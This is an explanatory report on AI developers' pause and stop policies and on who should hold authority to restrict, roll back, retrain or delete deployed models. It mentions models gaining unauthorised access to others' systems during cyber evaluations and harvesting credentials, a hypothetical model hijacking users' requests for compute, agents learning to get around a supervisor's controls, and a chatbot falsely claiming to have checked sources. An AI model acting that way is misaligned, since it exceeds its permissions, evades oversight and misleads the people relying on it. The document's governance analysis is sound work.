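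Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, which is a partial version of Beer's alarm channel. In March Anthropic published updated reporting rules, which added more channels for reports and a way to ask informally whether something is a violation.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old structure with two kinds of document. A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out goals for security, alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward them. A *Risk Report* explains why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic (2026) presented the change as making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

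The policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now commits to following the industry-wide recommendations only where it can be confident that its competitors are following them too. It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet.

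The argument against stopping depends on how much a stop would raise the risk from rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's models contribute 1 unit of risk a year and everyone else's contribute 4. If Anthropic stops, its unit disappears, but some of its customers and researchers move to less careful rivals. If that adds 0.5 to the rivals' risk, the total falls from 5 to 4.5 and stopping was right, but if it adds 1.5, the total rises to 5.5. The true figure is very hard to measure, and it surely depends on how long the pause lasts. Few customers would leave over a delay of several weeks to a model they have never used, so the argument is much stronger against an indefinite stop than against a short one.

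Critics focused on the missing promise. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* called its removal a striking change that had gone largely unnoticed during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Others objected that reports and roadmaps collect information about danger but don't stop anyone from training the next model. A defender could answer that later laws often make voluntary practices the minimum requirement, even if no company has bound itself to them.

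In April Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. It always had that freedom, so the clarification doesn't answer the critics. Outsiders who think a model's safeguards are inadequate can now argue only that a pause would be wise, whereas before they could hold Anthropic to its commitment.

### A threshold that is hard to read

The new policy still has thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double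 the pace, the gain in one year would be 9², or 81 times.

After examining Anthropic's records and interviewing its staff, the research organisation METR reported on 5 November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80% of the speed-up likely due to Anthropic's own use of AI. In the policy's example, that range would mean improvement by a factor of between about 17 (9^1.3) and 729 (9^3) a year. METR measured only one kind of task, while the threshold covers capabilities in general. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

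So reasonable people could disagree about whether the threshold has been reached. Anthropic had faced this difficulty two weeks before the February rewrite, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold. It admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like.

For this threshold, the company plans more ambitious security research, outside review of its Risk Reports, and central logs of all critical development work. AI would search these logs for problems such as training data that conflicts with the company's stated principles. The company's recommendations for the industry go further and include controls that even a chief executive couldn't get around.

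### The pauses of July and August

On 23 July 2026, three days after OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations of its models. It says it also paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. Some were still paused at the end of August.

Anthropic had its own reasons for caution. According to Freedom Bunker, the company's share prospectus disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings.

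These measures were easy to reverse because they affected no customers and because a developer can remove a few risky environments from training while the others continue.

### A training run that started late

The later measures are known mainly from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that Amodei published on 30 November (Amodei, 2026). Amodei called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers should slow down enough to proceed safely. For its next model, Anthropic had moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

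*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The delay also helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), a Japanese account of the essay, adds that the company now requires tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models and is reviewing its training environments and pretraining data.

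Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Even without an incident, there is good reason to wait before a training run, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet and faults in the training data are much easier to correct beforehand. Suppose a full run takes 16 weeks and a fault discovered afterwards would mean repeating it. On time alone, a six-week review is worthwhile if it has a better than 37.5% (6/16) chance of preventing a repeat. In practice, a company that finds the fault late may not repeat the run, because it will already have a finished, expensive model and will be tempted to cover the fault with a filter.

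Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller-scale research continued, though, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but that doesn't prove investors thought the delay was harmless, since Tech Trenches notes that funds tracking a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

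The same post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins. This is right, but there is some earlier evidence of a delay. In a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently chosen to delay a pretraining run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble, so Anthropic probably did delay a run.

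The condition for starting is weaker than the evidence for the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but it hasn't published how it will judge that progress or who will decide. OpenAI didn't publish either of these when it restarted its largest run in August.

### The release pause and the models of 9 November

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited full internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests. Scripps News quotes him on the "costly delays" that resulted. Yet Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

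Mythos 5.2 is easier to explain because only vetted organisations can use it, so it never had a general release. Fable 5.2 is public, which has two likely explanations. The pause may have begun after 9 November, since press accounts of the essay call it recent but give no date. Or the pause may apply only to newer and more capable models. Tech Trenches interprets it that way, and Scripps News treats the November models as updates to existing ones. Freedom Bunker also mentions reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model far more capable than anything it sells.

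The second explanation seems more likely because it also fits the limit on internal use. Either way, the pause affected customers less than the phrase "paused releases" suggests. Rojas found that every current Claude model was still available on 1 December.

Anthropic had held back a finished model before. In October, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That delay was longer than the six-week one in November but attracted less attention.

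### A wait that needs no decision

Amodei also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, staff may use the model for security and safety research if the company has found it safe for internal use. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. According to The Straits Times, he thinks models can't yet do this without people but may be able to soon. He compared the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

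The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a reactor operator inserts the rods when something has gone wrong or an instrument suggests it has, whereas a fixed wait applies even if nobody has noticed a problem. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge whether an alarm justified stopping a test, and they judged wrongly. A fixed wait reverses the default, so someone who wants to use the model early has to ask for an exception. It also means a junior researcher doesn't have to accuse colleagues of recklessness to get two weeks for tests.

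How much the wait slows a developer depends on how fast it already builds models. If a generation takes T days to build and the wait is w days, the developer can build at most 365/(T + w) generations a year. This assumes that each new model has to help build the next one from the start.

| Days to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 a year | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
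| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A 14-day wait makes little difference at the slower speeds. If automation shortened the cycle to ten days, the same wait would more than halve the number of generations, and a 90-day wait would cut it by nine tenths. The wait therefore acts as a speed limit, but progress doesn't stop, because the previous model continues doing research in the meantime.

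A wait is useful only if people learn something during it. Suppose a hidden fault takes 30 days to find on average, with the same chance of being found each day. The chance of finding it within d days is 1 − e^(−d/30), which is 37% for 14 days, 86% for 60 and 95% for 90. OpenAI realised what its agents had done to Hugging Face 55 days after their first unintended internet access in May, so a 14-day wait would have been too short.

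The wait also ends automatically. Researchers can then start using the model without anyone having concluded that it is safe, so a developer still needs someone with the authority to extend the wait or stop the work. Someone also has to decide at the start whether a model "advances the frontier" and whether a project counts as safety work. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably could count as both safety and capability work. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic draws this line itself, with no published record of which projects used the new model. The post notes that, according to the essay, an outside evaluator could judge the line, but Tech Trenches found no commitment to have one check it.

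### The proposed legal wait, and the objections

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait, of about 60 to 90 days, before any developer uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. According to Mynavi News, the proposal would also require developers to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. They would have to publicly report serious incidents, give evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and submit to tests by the government or firms it licenses. The authorities could block training, internal use or release under a defined procedure.

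*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's view that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could pass stricter laws.

Some objections concern the official who would hold the power. Freedom Bunker cites Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks the regulator would be a single point of failure. He also thinks Amodei has written at length about making AI trustworthy without asking the same of the people who could switch it off. The letter that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June gave no criteria for lifting the suspension, which supports his objection. The objection is weaker against the wait itself, which applies to everyone for a fixed time and leaves an official little to decide until someone wants to extend it.

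Le Pogam also suspects that large companies want rules only they can afford. A newcomer would pay for the same tests and lose the same 90 days with far less money. The proposal covers only developers at or near the frontier, so small firms would be exempt until they were close to catching up.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. If American companies delayed every generation by 60 to 90 days and their Chinese rivals didn't wait, a six-month lead would last two or three generations, and a 12-month lead four to six. This overstates the loss, since the older models keep working and safety research continues, but the loss isn't small. Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers while seeking an agreement with their government. That could work for a few years, but it makes the delay depend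 on a second policy that Anthropic doesn't control.

Other critics object because they are more worried about AI. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's offices called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but doubts that tests and risk reports would do much to constrain a company determined to game them. He also thinks developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion. This seems the most serious gap because, since February, no written rule has required Anthropic to stop unilaterally, so the promise depends on what Amodei and his colleagues believe.

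Anthropic had also been privately showing members of Congress a narrower draft bill, which leaked in October, according to Tech Trenches. Only the Commerce Department could have sought to halt a model, by asking a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic employee said two days after the first report that the company would revise that part. The draft would have required the government to persuade a judge before withdrawing Fable 5, whereas the November proposal would let an agency block a model itself. A developer's protection from a mistaken order would then depend on the procedure, which Amodei has yet to put into a bill.

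## Proposals for dividing the authority, and a worked allocation

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies cover who may release a model in more detail than who may stop, restore or permanently change one already in use. Three proposals by outside researchers partly fill this gap, but none assigns each of these actions to a particular person. Applying the proposals to an invented developer shows what a full set of assignments might look like and where it would fail.

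### Graded corrections to a deployed model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, adapted incident response from cybersecurity to AI models that prove dangerous after release. They wanted developers to have more options than ignoring a fault or shutting everything down, so they listed measures of increasing severity:

- *Limits on users*: block particular accounts, or keep access only for approved ones (an *allowlist*).
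- *Limits on frequency*: cap the number of prompts, users or applications.
- *Limits on abilities*: filter answers, shorten the text a model can take into account, or stop customers from training their own versions.
- *Limits on uses*: ban high-stakes applications, or cut off tools such as a web browser.
- *Shutdown*: remove the model from the market, switch off its computers or destroy it, perhaps with a ban on its return until an independent review approves.

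*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives an example of limiting a model's abilities. In February 2024, Google temporarily stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people.

O'Brien and colleagues also describe a process with four stages. During *preparation*, the developer sets triggers, assigns roles and agrees on substitutes with customers who can't safely go without the model. *Monitoring* means looking for faults and reporting serious ones to people who can act. During *execution*, staff contain the harm and then repair its cause. *Recovery* includes testing the repair, ideally with outsiders, and finding out why nobody caught the fault earlier. The developer should also check its contracts, because a penalty for interrupted service could push it to restore a model before it is safe.

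O'Brien and colleagues left the division of authority out of their scope, but one of their invented scenarios shows why it matters. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of a model's answers are unrelated to the question. People see a tenth of those answers, and other programs receive the rest. An automatic limit cuts off most users once 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. If that means 3% of all answers, complaints can reach at most 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.5% in the first hour. Even if everyone who sees a bad answer complains, they won't reach 3% until the share of bad answers doubles to 30%.

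By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that a hack occurred, but it doesn't yet know who or what caused it. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader follows the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them. Later tests show that the model itself had hijacked other users' requests to get more computing power. Until the shutdown, customers on the allowlist continue to receive wrong answers. They are on the list because they need the model most, so its errors may also harm them most.

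### What developers have adopted since 2023

In July 2023 several leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That October, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) found that the commitments left gaps in monitoring and incident response after release. Developers have since filled some of these gaps. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies. Nine of them state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. The count includes Anthropic's policy as it stood before its 2026 rewrite.

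Monitoring has become a more standard requirement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that both a US government risk profile for generative AI and the European Union's code of practice call for it. Developers can sign the EU code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a company must describe how it allocates responsibility for serious risks and keep relevant records before an incident happens, because they may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the incident. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

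Developers have adopted most of the tools that O'Brien and colleagues listed, but they have no common rule on who should use them or when. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still calls for standard instructions on when to cut off access, freeze further training or roll a model back.

### A named person, an outside stop and two clocks

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, start from the people who make decisions and argue that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They ask every developer to state publicly who can stop a system, who outside the company can check that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They say an acceptable answer has to include a named person, a date, a number others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, and that companies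 which have never stopped anything should admit it.

Most current policies fall short of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Microsoft 75% for defining who is responsible for each risk, although the company's framework mentions only "Executive Officers (or their delegates)". Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept that wording, because it doesn't identify whom to ask afterwards.

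One proposal is to record each important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the decision could still be undone, with the outcome added later. An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not those who objected.

The supervisor would work inside the company with an employee's access, but several developers would share the cost through a common fund, so that no company paid its own supervisor. Bank supervisors have a similar position. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model whose abilities exceed a set level, or the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test system. These powers cover new activities better than models already in service, so the supervisor might be unable to withdraw a released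 chatbot that became dishonest.

The *two clocks* are the time a developer takes to build a new model and the time an independent team takes to check it. Suppose a developer builds a model every 90 days, and one team needs 120 days to review each. The team finishes its first review on day 210 and its fourth on day 570. The fourth model was ready on day 360, so its review is finished 210 days after the model is ready, compared with 120 for the first. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the resulting backlog of unresolved questions *review debt*. They don't treat either clock as a measure of safety, since a long review can still be poor. They want the developer to fix in advance what reviewers must finish before the next step. A pause under this rule lasts until that work is done, whereas Anthropic's wait is set at 14 days.

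A company could publish the names of its decision-makers and their deadlines now, without anyone else's agreement. It would need a contract to give an outsider the power to stop it, and that power would last only if it were written into law. The supervisor would also need rules that allow a fast appeal, end an emergency stop after a short period unless an independent body extends it, and require a record of each decision not to act. Anthropic had no such protection when the US government made it withdraw Claude Fable 5.

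The evidence for the proposal is thin. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older arrangements, from football referees to bank capital rules, but they chose the examples themselves and acknowledge that these don't show what would work for AI. Three of the four researchers also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions. Publishing names seems worth trying anyway because it takes little effort. The outside stop could do more good, but also more harm if the supervisor is careless.

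### Making sure that some intervention still works

A named person with full authority can't help if the controls no longer work. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, examine how this can happen in systems of many AI agents. In their example, some agents plan delivery routes and others send out vehicles. A supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes. But the agents learn to save old routes and repair broken connections, so the next time the supervisor closes a region, vehicles go there anyway. The usual tests find nothing wrong, because every agent has kept to its role.

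Han and Boyle therefore require that, at every step of a system's growth, the supervisor has at least one intervention that works and leaves the service useful. Let h be the system's history so far and J_auth(h) the set of interventions that the supervisor is authorised to use. For each intervention J, Risk(J) is the worst-case probability of a specified harm, allowing for ways in which the agents might adapt. Service(J) is the amount of useful service that remains. With a ceiling ε on risk and a floor u on service, the feasible interventions are

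F(h) = {J in J_auth(h) : Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u}.

The condition is that F(h) is never empty. A complete shutdown meets any limit on risk but fails any minimum service level above zero, so a developer whose only control is an off switch doesn't satisfy the condition.

The same thing could happen to a single chatbot. Suppose an assistant can pay bills, and the harm is a payment the user never approved. Let ε be a 1% chance a month and u be 80% of normal service. An update then gives the assistant a web browser.

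| Intervention | Service kept | Risk before the update | Risk after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter requests about payments | 95% | 3% | 9% |
| Switch off the payment tool | 90% | 0.5% | 6% |
| Switch off all tools | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Withdraw the assistant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the update, switching off the payment tool meets both limits. After it, no option does, because the assistant can fill in a shop's payment form through the browser. The developer could solve this by having the bank require approval from the user's phone for each payment. If that kept 88% of service and reduced the risk to 0.6%, it would meet both limits. Engineers should test it before the browser goes live, so that at least one option always meets both limits.

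Han and Boyle want developers to keep a *revocability record* for this purpose. It lists each intervention, what it should block, the assumptions behind it, the evidence that it works and the events that should prompt a new test. For the payment tool, one such event would be adding another tool that can send data to a website. Anyone proposing an update would then have to state which interventions it preserves, replaces or leaves in doubt.

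They also propose, as a starting point for debate, separating the right to restrict from the right to restore. Restrictions authorised in advance would take effect immediately, with a review afterwards. Restoration would need new evidence and independent approval.

The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments. Nobody can calculate the worst-case risk for a general-purpose chatbot with much confidence. Somebody must also choose ε and u, and so decide whose safety and whose service count. The record is useful even without exact numbers, because an engineer can try to switch off payments and see whether they stop.

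### An allocation for an invented developer

Suppose a developer with 300 staff runs one chatbot for the public and for 40 hospital pharmacies. A duty engineer is on shift at all hours. The head of deployment runs the service, the training lead changes the model, and the safety lead reports to the board's safety committee. A fund shared by several developers pays an outside reviewer. The allocation below is an invented example that nobody has tested.

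| Intervention | Who may start it | Who must ratify it | Time limit | Evidence for restoring | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage limit | Duty engineer | Head of deployment, within a day afterwards | Lapses after 3 days unless renewed | A trial without the limit on 1% of users | Time, reason and users affected |
| System prompt change | Any engineer | A second engineer beforehand; nobody for a return to the last tested text | Emergency wording lapses after 14 days unless renewed | The old text passes tests for the reported fault | Both texts, and the full text the model received |
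| Rollback | Duty engineer, to the previous version only | Head of deployment, within a day afterwards | 30 days to repair or abandon the newer version | The newer version passes the tests it failed | Versions of the weights, prompt, tools and stored data |
| Retraining | Training lead | Safety lead beforehand, using tests her own staff ran | Old weights stay ready for 90 days | The old weights pass today's tests | Data, limits set in advance, results and objections |
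| Withdrawal | Head of deployment | Chief executive beforehand | Lapses after 7 days unless renewed | Safety lead tests the repair; outside reviewer agrees | Cause, people harmed and customers cut off |
| Retirement with deletion of weights | Chief executive | Board committee and outside reviewer, separately, beforehand | 90 days' notice, then 30 days before deletion | Before deletion, a new reason to keep the model; afterwards, nothing can restore it | Reasons, objections and proof that no copy remains |

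The required approval depends mainly on how hard a measure is to undo. The duty engineer can impose a usage limit alone, but deletion needs two separate approvals and a delay. Retraining produces only a candidate model, which the safety lead can reject, as *Phorecaster365* (2026) recommends in a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting. The limits are set before training begins, as in an approved plan for a medical device.

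For a rollback, engineers also record the version of the stored data, because an update may have changed it. If it has, they may have to restore an earlier copy of the model's memory or convert the current memory back to the old format, according to *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026).

### A misuse report at night

At 2:10 a.m. a security researcher reports that criminals have got past the chatbot's safeguards and are using its e-mail tool to send personalised fraud messages. By 2:30 the duty engineer has confirmed the report. She imposes a usage limit, which cuts the number of messages from 30,000 an hour to 12,000, but the criminals keep opening new accounts. The previous version has the same weakness, so a rollback won't help. Under the allocation in the table, only the head of deployment can start a withdrawal and only the chief executive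 can approve it, and neither answers the phone until 7:00. If one message in 1,000 deceives somebody, another 12 × 4.5 = 54 people lose money in those four and a half hours.

The table has treated withdrawal as a grave decision because of its effect on users, although it is quick and usually reversible. It has also treated it as all or nothing. The engineer needed only to switch off the e-mail tool, which the pharmacies don't use. Two changes would have let her do that:

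- The duty engineer may withdraw a tool, a group of users or the whole model for up to 12 hours without approval, starting with the narrowest measure likely to work.
- The chief executive must confirm or narrow the withdrawal within those 12 hours. Lifting it still requires the evidence in the table.

This will cause some needless stops. If 20 engineers take turns on duty and each has a 1% chance a month of withdrawing something by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in a month is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, which works out to two or three mistakes a year. Most would affect a single tool for a few hours, which seems acceptable compared with 54 victims in one night. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for shutdown, which would keep the worst mistakes rare.

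The engineer may also face pressure the next morning from colleagues whose customers have complained. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let only the supervisor see the names of people who object, but in a company of 300 everyone knows who was on duty. It would help more if the managers responsible for sales had no say over her pay, and if any review judged her by what she knew at 2:30. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare badly designed penalties to a league table that rewards surgeons for refusing the sickest patients. Similarly, an engineer who expects to be blamed for every false alarm will wait until she is certain before acting.

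Suppose instead that the e-mail tool could not be separated and she had withdrawn the whole chatbot. The pharmacies might reasonably ask to keep it. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) sets out the view that the organisation that bears an action's consequences should have the final say over it. That is a good reason to let each pharmacy switch the chatbot off or forbid certain uses without asking the developer, but a weaker reason to let a pharmacy keep it running, since the fraud victims bear consequences too. The developer could put the pharmacies on an allowlist if their accounts are secure, but it should first check that the fault doesn't affect their chatbot's answers.

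The repair takes nine days. Under the original table, the withdrawal lapses after seven, and the e-mail tool comes back although nobody has shown that it is safe. An expiry date prevents a restriction from becoming permanent by neglect, but it also restores the service without evidence. A third change separates the two:

- If nobody has decided by the deadline, the withdrawal stays in place and the decision passes to the outside reviewer, who has three days to set conditions for ending it.

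Usage limits can still lapse automatically, because staff rarely impose them for severe problems. If staff impose a limit because of a dangerous fault, they should treat it as a withdrawal.

Restoring the tool doesn't help the people who have already lost money. *AI Debris* (2026) recommends naming an officer to deal with the risks that remain after a system is withdrawn. In this case, the officer would warn the banks and try to trace the recipients.

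### A decline in honesty over twelve weeks

About a month before the fraud, the chatbot begins to claim more often that it has checked a source when it hasn't. The rate starts at 2.0% of answers and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each of the next 12 weekly updates, reaching 4.4%. The safety lead approves every update because each increase is well within the half-point margin she allows between one version and the next.

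Better tests alone would probably not have revealed this week by week. To distinguish 2.2% from 2.0% at the usual 95% level, her staff would have had to grade roughly 40,000 answers from each version. They would have needed only about 400 from each to distinguish 4.4% from 2.0%. Comparing each version with a fixed earlier one, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, therefore makes a slow decline much easier to see. If she had set a limit of one percentage point of change from that version, she could have stopped the sixth update.

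When users complain in week 8, the training lead adds an emergency instruction telling the chatbot not to claim checks it hasn't made. This helps a little. The instruction should lapse after 14 days, but an engineer renews it each time because nobody wants to risk removing it. The table gives only the training lead, the person with the most knowledge, the authority to start retraining, and her team is busy with a new version. She may also be slow to accept that her own updates caused the decline.

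A rollback looks quicker, but the duty engineer can go back only one week, to a version that makes false claims in 4.2% of answers. The version from 12 weeks ago is more honest. However, it lacks the repair that stopped the e-mail fraud, and it can't read the current format of users' stored memories. Restoring it would reopen the earlier fault. The table needs four more changes:

- The safety lead compares each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the latest.
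- She may start retraining or a longer rollback herself. The training lead has ten working days to object in writing, and the chief executive settles any disagreement.
- The person who imposed an emergency instruction or a usage limit may renew it once. After that, the safety lead must order a repair, end it, or send it through normal approval as a permanent change.
- Engineers keep three earlier versions ready and retest them whenever the tools, stored data or restrictions change. The revocability record lists the results.

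With these changes, the safety lead could order retraining in week 8 and use a tested older version, with the e-mail repair added, until the retrained model was ready. Users might lose some recent improvements for a few weeks. That seems better than letting the decline continue, though a pharmacy that relied on one of those improvements could disagree.

### Approval that becomes routine

The safety lead now approves about 50 updates a year. If she has never refused one, either the training team makes very few mistakes or she is missing them. If one proposal in 20 has a serious fault, the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so her record would be a reason to look more closely.

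Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. This is more informative than counting refusals, because a good objection often leads the proposer to correct a plan before anyone has to reject it. Their collection of older rules includes one from the Babylonian Talmud that freed the accused if every judge voted to convict, because no judge had found anything to say in his defense. A developer shouldn't copy that rule, but it could ask one reviewer to argue against each major update.

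It could also test the approval process directly by having the outside reviewer add a few deliberately faulty proposals each year and see how many the safety lead approves. Engineers would have to make sure that none of the faulty proposals could reach users.

More test data won't make up for a biased evaluator. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* describes simulations in which a simple rule for accepting updates led to harm in none of 3,000 trials when the evaluator was slightly too optimistic, and in 2,997 when the bias was larger. The result was the same whether the sample size was 5,000 or 80,000. The safety lead's staff should therefore have no stake in the release, and they should sometimes have people check the software that grades the answers.

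### Competitors that do not stop

While the developer's chatbot is offline, its customers can go to a rival with the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues recognise that careful companies may lose out from a shutdown while careless ones gain. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, but few other programs depended on either. Withdrawing a model does more damage as more businesses build on it.

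One suggested remedy is a pool, like shipowners' mutual insurance, that refunds part of the cost of withdrawing a model. Suppose a three-day withdrawal would cost the developer $3 million and prevent $10 million of harm, of which the developer would bear $2 million through lawsuits and lost trust. Without the pool, it would keep the model running. If the pool refunded half the cost, withdrawal would cost the developer $1.5 million, less than the $2 million it would otherwise lose. The pool should not pay a company that skipped its tests, because that would reward carelessness.

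Rosenbacke and colleagues would make outside orders to stop training or release binding only once enough developers had signed up. This protects the first company to sign, but it could delay the arrangement for years. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had agreed to the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments but had not published a framework. The duty engineer's power to take the model offline at night to stop a fraud doesn't need to wait for other developers to sign up, because the company will rarely lose many customers over a few hours offline.

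### Copies that nobody can recall

Now suppose the developer had published the weights of a smaller model a year earlier, and the same method gets past its safeguards. The duty engineer can remove the file from the company's website, but thousands of people already have it. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the developer can't enforce restrictions on them. The kind of supervisor Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would work inside a company, but no company controls the downloaded copies. Han and Boyle leave open how several organisations, each with partial control, could together control the whole.

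O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI services run on rented computers, so cloud companies could investigate a report of misuse and shut down a customer's copy of a model. This would need an agreed way to report misuse and to appeal a shutdown, since a cloud company could otherwise cut off a harmless user by mistake. Cloud companies couldn't shut down a small model running on somebody's own machine.

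The developer's best chance to control those copies is before it publishes the weights. The table has no row for publication, so a product manager could approve it as an ordinary release. Like deletion, publication can't be undone, because nobody can stop everyone else from running the model once its weights are public. It should therefore need the same safeguards as deletion, with separate approvals from the board committee and the outside reviewer and 30 days between the decision and publication.
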